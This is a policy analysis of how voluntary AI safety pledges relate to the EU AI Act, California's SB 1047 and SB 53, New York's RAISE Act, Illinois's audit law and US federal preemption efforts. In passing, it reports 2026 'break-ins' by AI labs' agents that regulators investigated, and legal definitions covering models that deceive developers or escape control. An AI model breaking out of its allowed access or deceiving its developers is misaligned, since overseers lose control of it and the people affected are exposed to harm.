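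That summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents soon became the main subject. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the regulator would have had only what the companies chose to send.

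On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies did report incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. She also described testing by outside experts as a duty under the Act. Article 55 requires testing, but only the code mentions outside experts, so the code may already be shaping how officials read the law.

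The Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. No court has settled the matter. If the lawyers are right, the Seoul commitments go further than the Act in one respect, because they include assessing risks before and during training where appropriate.

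No fine is known to have followed by 4 December 2026. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had established no breach, and in November Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Four months is a short time to build a case, and the Commission's resources are also limited. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) put the AI Office's staff at 145, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission also faces American pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law that summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

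### Bridge or substitute in Europe

The EU's bill, like Canada's, came before the voluntary deals, but unlike Canada's, it passed. As of 4 December 2026, binding rules on testing, security and reporting are in force, though the Commission has yet to penalise anyone under them.

The influence of the voluntary deals appears in the code, not in the Act's basic duties. The Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it arranged the drafting, and by then many AI companies had promised safety frameworks with risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments. The drafters may have taken the idea from Seoul or from earlier company frameworks, but in either case a voluntary practice became an accepted way to comply with the Act.

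The Center for Data Innovation, and later three governments with votes in the Council, used voluntary deals to argue against the rule. The governments' attempt failed because Parliament already had a bill and could withhold its consent.

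## California: one safety bill vetoed, a narrower one signed

While EU officials were arranging the drafting of their code, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required AI companies to do much of what they had promised in Washington and Seoul. Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, cleared both houses in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also written by Wiener. With both bills, companies had to take a position on a specific text.

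### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. Someone who trained such a model further on new data would have counted as a developer only after spending more than $10 million on that training.

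Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and write a "safety and security protocol". It would have had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to California's Attorney General on request. The developer would also have needed the ability to stop the training and switch off every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

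Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered acts by a model with little human supervision that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm were "unreasonable", a judgement that the Seoul deal leaves to each company.

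From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each company's compliance every year, and the company would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Companies would also have had to tell the Attorney General about any safety incident within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat. For a model that just met the cost threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court would have judged whether a developer took reasonable care by considering the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company that followed its own protocol could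 therefore still have lost the case because its rivals had committed to more.

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill's findings mention no voluntary deal. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so its safety protocols can't have originated there. The White House commitments and the first company frameworks were already available to him.

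### What the companies wrote

OpenAI cited the voluntary deals in opposing the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that rules for frontier models should be federal, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. To show that Washington was already acting, the company listed the White House commitments, the executive order, the G7 process and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

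OpenAI argued that the statute should come from Congress, and didn't claim that voluntary promises made one unnecessary. But its letter named three federal bills it supported, and none of their stated aims requires a developer to test a model. OpenAI said the bills would give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to research computing and educate an AI workforce. It also wrote that it had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which it said included the voluntary commitments. The order and the commitments were separate documents, and companies don't sign executive orders, so merging the two made the voluntary deal look more like law than it was.

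Business groups used the pledges more directly. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition urged legislators to vote no and support a national approach, adding that "many of our members have signed on to the White House voluntary commitments". Axios had warned about this use of the pledges in July 2023. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and allies such as TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association asked Newsom for a veto. They again cited the pledges and offered to support "something similar" in California, by executive order or by a bill the following year. SIIA and CTA (2024), two other technology trade groups, wanted companies to work with the federal AI Safety Institute, where cooperation was voluntary.

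The pledges were only a supporting argument in these letters. The chamber devoted far more space to liability, compliance costs and the identity checks that cloud companies would have to run on large customers. It overstated its case when it wrote that developers would have to guarantee what other people did with their models, since the final bill required "reasonable care". Still, a company that releases its model weights for anyone to download had some reason to worry about lawsuits over versions it no longer controlled.

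That was one of Meta's main objections. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, wrote in June 2024 that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would discourage companies from keeping their technology open, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his complaint that it created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". A month earlier, in Seoul, Meta had promised to set its own risk thresholds. The two positions are compatible because no court could judge whether Meta's Seoul thresholds were good enough.

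Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, ThePrint reported. Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

Anthropic treated the voluntary deals as a reason to legislate. In July, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it couldn't support the bill as written, but that the required protocols were similar in spirit to the frameworks companies had promised in Seoul. It had already applied its own framework to two product launches and found the burden reasonable. It also doubted that the private sector had "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks on its own.

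However, Anthropic wanted the state to require a framework without prescribing its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly make sure companies published their frameworks, followed them and told the truth about them. If a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it wasn't certain. It said a weakness of the voluntary system was that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their frameworks or test results, though the Federal Trade Commission might have disputed that. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would in theory be better, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

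### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting.

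Newsom's veto message doesn't mention the voluntary commitments. He rejected the argument that California should leave the subject to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work as an example of the evidence that rules should be based on. The business groups had cited the pledges to him three weeks earlier, but nothing in his stated reasons suggests that this persuaded him.

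Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not have been his only ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by computing power and leaves out small specialised ones. If the threshold had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed that bill too. The duties changed much more than the threshold did, which suggests that how much SB 1047 demanded mattered to him at least as much as how it selected models.

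Senator Scott Wiener responded in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose workable guardrails based on evidence about what frontier models could do. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. The group published its final report in June 2025. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

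Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, compared an earlier version of the bill with the report. Both called for stronger whistleblower protection. The experts had pointed out that an action may be clearly risky and violate a company's policies without breaking any law. For example, skipping a safety test that a company voluntarily promised to run isn't a crime, so a law that protects only people who report crimes won't help an employee who reports it.

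The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, despite federal efforts to override state AI laws. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

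A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon, an AI-run cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The framework must describe the company's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and protection of unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

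All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

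Only the Attorney General can enforce the duties on frameworks and reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The maximum penalty under SB 1047 started at $10 million, but it applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

### A Seoul promise beside the statutory duty

The duty to publish and follow a framework is close to the main promise of the Seoul deal.

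| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | 20 organisations that chose to sign | Every developer above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company |
| Can the company rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it explains the change publicly | Yes, but within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and its reasons |
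| What if risk stays too high? | It promises not to develop or deploy the model | No separate ban; it must do whatever its framework provides |
| Who can act on a breach? | Nobody under the deal itself | The Attorney General |

SB 53 requires a company to follow its current safety framework, but not to keep the same commitments in later versions. Suppose a company's framework requires outside experts to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and the company releases a model without that test. Under the Seoul deal, it would face bad publicity. Under SB 53, it would be breaking the law, even though no statute required it to use outside experts. But if it had removed the requirement before the release and published its reasons on time, it would probably have complied.

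Violations may also be hard to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the act for having no systematic check on compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 1047's yearly audit would have been such a check. California turned to AI auditors only in 2026, in separate laws. The paper also quotes Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

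The duty to report incidents is narrow as well. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did not automatically count as critical safety incidents under the act. The definition covers certain events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. An event without such harm counts only if a model deceived its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

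### The companies and SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a Meta spokesman called the bill a step towards the balanced regulation Meta wanted, though he thought it could be improved. His comments were much friendlier than Meta's letter about SB 1047.

In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. Companies can decline to sign either, so a voluntary agreement could have satisfied a state requirement. There is a reasonable argument for this, because a company that already gives the EU's AI Office detailed reports would add little safety by writing similar ones for California. But California's rules would then have depended on documents that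 other governments could change.

Trade groups remained more hostile to the bill than the companies were. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee cautioned that some groups might not yet have taken recent amendments into account. Two years earlier, Chamber of Progress's chief executive had described the White House deal as a stopgap until Congress acted.

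### Did the pledges shape the law or limit it?

There is good evidence for one reading of these events, that the pledges created practices which California then made compulsory. SB 53's findings state that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The findings do not name the White House or Seoul deals. Senator Scott Wiener's office was more explicit, announcing that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the act as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce.

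The less flattering reading is that the pledges set a ceiling on regulation, so the law required little beyond what companies already did. Anthropic's letter of July 2024 supports this. In it, the company asked California to drop the proposed new agency and the cloud customer checks, let developers write their own frameworks, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports. SB 53 follows all of these suggestions, but it omits Anthropic's proposal to make companies share liability when a poor framework contributes to a catastrophe. In that respect, the law is weaker than what Anthropic, a company it regulates, had proposed.

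SB 1047 built on the same voluntary frameworks and added audits, a shutdown capability and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Both houses passed it, so the pledges didn't stop the legislature from going further than the companies had. Newsom vetoed the bill after a campaign in which the pledges were a minor argument. The pledges probably did matter to the next bill, SB 53. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and he could draw on the frameworks for duties that companies could hardly call impossible, since they had already accepted them. SB 53 also goes beyond the Seoul deal, notably by requiring incident reports to the state and protection for whistleblowers.

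### Labels on AI-generated content

Another California law, SB 942, covers the same ground as the White House promise about marking AI-generated sound and images. Newsom signed it ten days before he vetoed SB 1047. It requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting the system's output. Like the promise, the law exempts text. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026.

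In SB 942, unlike in SB 53, the legislature decided what companies have to do, which makes the law stricter than its voluntary counterpart. A company can't comply by publishing its own policy on labels and following it.

### The four questions for each bill

California was not a party to the 2023 deals and had announced no successor to them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to keep working on legislation, and within a year he signed a narrower bill.

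SB 1047 never took effect. SB 53, which is in force as of 4 December 2026, requires public reports on new models. It regulates testing and security less directly, by requiring large developers to describe their own measures and carry them out.

SB 53 has a stronger link to the voluntary deals than any other American measure so far. Its findings refer to the companies' frameworks, its author said it codified the companies' promises, and it contains the phrase "unreleased model weights" from the White House text. Some of that link may come from the companies' earlier frameworks rather than from the deals themselves.

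Opponents used the deals against SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce presented the White House pledges as part of a national alternative to the bill, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. Four months after Newsom's veto, Trump revoked the executive order that both had also relied on.

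## New York and Illinois: reporting duties and outside audits

New York and Illinois have written into law much of what companies promised in 2023 and 2024, but as of 4 December 2026 the main duties in both states have yet to take effect. New York's begin on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but developers there won't have to follow a safety framework or hire an outside auditor until 2028. Both laws borrow heavily from California's SB 53. The largest addition is the compulsory audit, which provides the regular check on compliance that SB 53 lacks.

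### How New York's bill changed

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version was more like SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, than SB 53. The text published by the New York State Senate used the same thresholds for computing power and cost as SB 1047. It also covered models trained to imitate a model above those thresholds, a technique called knowledge distillation. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

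Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the original version "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to the law firm Jones Walker, she obtained a test based on $500 million in revenue instead of computing costs, lower penalties, and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

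The rewriting brought New York's act close to California's. It also widened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from 100 people dead or injured to more than 50. But the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### What New York will require

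The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited universities doing academic research and distinguishes frontier developers from large ones as SB 53 does.

As in California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover "in detail". With every new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the new office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

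New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. However, New York defines an incident as narrowly as California does, so developers still don't have to report events outside that definition.

Large developers must also file a registration statement naming their main owners, their offices in the state and three contacts for officials. They renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. This section of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). New York will know from the registrations which companies it regulates, whereas the US Commerce Department could only estimate how many its proposed 2024 rule would cover.

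New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

### What Illinois will have audited

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 2028, Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with that section. Its duties include following a framework, publishing a report with each new model and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor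 doesn't have to check them.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but it doesn't need a state licence. It can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

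The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the company has "substantially complied", describing any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the company could improve. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company may make redactions only to protect specific interests, such as trade secrets or public safety. Even officials who request the report are entitled only to a redacted version under this provision.

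If a company skips an outside test that its framework requires, California's Attorney General might hear of it only from a whistleblower or a journalist. In Illinois, an auditor could ask for the test records and would have to report a material deviation. Illinois's Attorney General could use a bad report as evidence in a lawsuit, but the report wouldn't stop the company from selling the model. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and failing to hire an auditor is itself a violation.

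If the framework never called for outside testing, the auditor would have no missing test to report. The main difference from the White House commitments of 2023 is that their signatories promised to have models tested "in part by independent experts", whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether a company obeys the act. The 2023 promise didn't say who would count as independent, what standard the experts would apply or whether anyone would publish their findings. Illinois has set rules on all three for its audits, but for model testing it requires a company only to describe its approach to using outsiders and to disclose how far they took part. A company could apparently disclose that no outsider took part and still comply, while breaking its 2023 promise.

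The Illinois act also contains a more careful version of the White House expiry clause, which did not specify what a new regulation had to contain or who would judge it. Under the act, a developer may comply by meeting a federal standard that the state agency has designated. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting and must require comparable independent audits. A company that chooses the federal route and then falls short of the federal standard violates state law.

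### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state would recognise as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' methods, independence and staff expertise, and convene working groups on standards. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly leaves developers free not to use these auditors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework", and McNerney says Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks itself.

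AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must give each company they audit a signed report, and they can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct to the state.

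California is therefore setting standards for auditors without creating much work for them, while Illinois requires audits but has only general standards. The two approaches may complement each other, since a company that needs an auditor for Illinois would have good reason to choose one California has recognised. But the first Illinois audits are due before California has to open its register.

### Why the companies supported them

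Anthropic endorsed both California bills, and OpenAI announced its support hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Both companies gave general reasons. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that a new chapter in AI capabilities "demands a new chapter for AI policy". Anthropic pointed to its record of building safeguards and said the world would benefit if companies had a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models together. Such verification would need trustworthy outsiders, so the statement is somewhat relevant to the bills, but it is hardly a specific argument for a register of auditors.

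This support is weak evidence that the companies wanted binding rules, because the bills required so little of them. SB 813 imposes no duty on developers. It even gives them a modest benefit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive. The Senate passed the bill's final version 37–0.

A company's position on a compulsory audit would be more informative. SB 1047 included such an audit, and Anthropic cautiously favoured the bill while OpenAI opposed it, but both were judging a much larger set of duties. IBM's 2024 complaint about burdensome regulation specifically targeted mandatory audits.

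Even if a law places little new burden on companies, the voluntary deals could still have been a bridge to it. If the deals had already led companies to write frameworks and test their models, a law requiring those things would add little burden. But the burden would be just as light if legislators had asked only for what companies would accept. New York gives some support to the second explanation, because its legislature passed a different bill and then replaced it with California's approach. Illinois fits that explanation less well, because legislators there started with much the same text and added a duty that companies had not promised to accept in 2023 or in Seoul.

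### Do the state laws conflict?

Opponents of state AI laws mostly complain about having to follow different rules in different states. OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of state laws" in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that about 1,200 state bills showed "50 states going in 50 different directions", according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), also describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork".

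Most bills never become law, though. The Commonplace article, an opinion piece against broad federal preemption, cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. The statutes on frontier models also overlap heavily. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same words, and the frameworks they require must cover the same ten subjects in the same order. Both use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard".

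| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
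| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

A company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule. One framework could serve all three states, and a report filed within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. The company would still have to deal with three state agencies and pay fees to two of them, but for a business with $500 million in revenue, that is a nuisance and hardly a serious obstacle.

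The complaint could become more serious if the laws diverge. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* already calls some of New York's provisions "a marked departure", and the state's new office can write its own regulations. In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) listed the bill as in committee. If it passed, New York officials would judge whether a framework was good enough, a decision that California and Illinois leave to the company.

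### The four questions

Neither state arranged the 2023 deals or announced that a law would follow them. Pritzker presented the Illinois act as a response to federal inaction, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The state laws partly filled in for the federal legislation that the Biden White House had said it would pursue.

New York and Illinois have both enacted binding rules on testing, security and reporting, but the main duties are not yet in force as of 4 December 2026. New York's take effect in four weeks, and the Illinois audit is more than a year away.

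The New York and Illinois laws are connected to the voluntary deals mostly through California's SB 53. New York's findings closely follow those in SB 53 and state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice. The Illinois act has no such findings, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Illinois's annual audit doesn't come from the White House or Seoul texts. Canada's code and SB 1047 had both included outside audits, but nothing in the Illinois act connects its audit to either.

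Opponents of these laws argued mainly about differing state rules, not about the voluntary deals. New York's legislature treated the companies' voluntary frameworks as a reason to act. It found that not all developers were giving the public enough information and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory.

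## Congress and the White House since 2025: efforts to override state laws

While California, New York and Illinois wrote safety rules for frontier models, President Trump and his allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. They wanted preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but there was no general federal AI law to override them. After Trump revoked Biden's executive order, no federal rule required developers to test, secure or report on their models. If Congress had removed the state laws without replacing them, little would have remained except the companies' own promises. Preemption could therefore have made the voluntary deals a substitute for regulation, even if nobody had argued that they should be one.

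### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress first tried a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which they put into a 2025 reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the ban, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

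The ban would have blocked California's SB 53, which Newsom had not yet signed. Senators' support for state regulation was probably weaker than the margin suggests, since a senator could want a single national standard and still reject a ban that came without one.

### What Executive Order 14365 could and couldn't do

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but it could not create one or cancel any state's law.

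According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, federal law does not displace California's SB 53. Federal law can displace a state law if Congress says so in a statute, if federal regulation is so extensive that it leaves no room for the states, or if the state law conflicts with a federal one. No act of Congress overrides SB 53, federal rules on frontier safety barely exist, and a company that publishes a safety framework for California breaks no federal law by doing so. Courts also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly said so, a principle the Supreme Court stated in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* in 1947.

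The order therefore told officials to use other means. The National Law Review described several of them as stalled in late May 2026.

| Instruction in the order | Position in late May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | The Justice Department set it up in January |
| The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state laws within 90 days | Unfinished, more than two months late |
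| States with "onerous" laws lose access to some federal broadband money | No finished Commerce review to base it on |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | Stalled |
| The Federal Trade Commission explains when its law on deception overrides state rules about AI outputs | Stalled |
| White House advisers propose legislation | The White House published a framework in March |

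The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce beyond the state's borders. SB 53 is somewhat open to that argument, because a company can hardly write one safety framework for California and another for everywhere else. The order also directed Commerce to look for disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment, the kind of challenge Nonnecke had predicted in 2023. SB 53 was still in force on 4 December, whatever the task force did after May.

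The broadband condition applied to "non-deployment" funds, the part of a large federal grant programme that doesn't pay for building networks. The condition could deter a state that was relying on the money, but a state willing to lose it could keep its law. The two commissions were potentially more powerful, because a federal regulation can displace state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed its policy on models that steer their answers. This may be a step towards the statement Trump requested, but it doesn't concern safety testing.

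### The letter to Utah

The White House also tried to stop states from passing new laws. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah state representative and former Google employee, was promoting HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. It had the same computing power and revenue thresholds, and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to the state. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and allowed whistleblowers to sue. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to be used by children.

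On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but the article says it then died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts may be true, since a sponsor may withdraw a bill he expects to lose.

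The letter had no legal force, but it probably helped stop the bill, given how easily the committee had approved it. Local objections may also have contributed. Fiefia's voters don't seem to have minded his position. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

### The March framework

On 20 March the White House published the legislative recommendations requested in the December order. In the four-page document, it asked Congress for a national standard and said that "states should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams. It argued that AI development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. It also said that states should not punish developers when others use their models unlawfully.

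The national security argument is somewhat persuasive for the most dangerous models. OpenAI had made it in 2024, when it wrote that rules on weapons risks should be federal. But the argument supports a federal safety law, and the framework proposed few new duties for developers. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said that preemption on these terms would "effectively mean no US regulation of AI at all", apart from the rules on sexual deepfakes. He was exaggerating, because consumer protection and civil rights laws still apply to AI companies, but preemption would leave almost no rules on testing, security and reporting.

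### From compulsory vetting to voluntary reviews

In early May 2026 the administration considered a much stricter policy for the most capable models. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos had raised fears that attackers could use such a model to exploit software flaws very quickly. According to the National Law Review, officials were discussing a system in which some frontier models would need government clearance before release, so companies could no longer decide alone that those models were safe enough. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

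About a month later, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies could still release a model without the government's permission. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, nevertheless described the order as a turn towards oversight, at least on national security.

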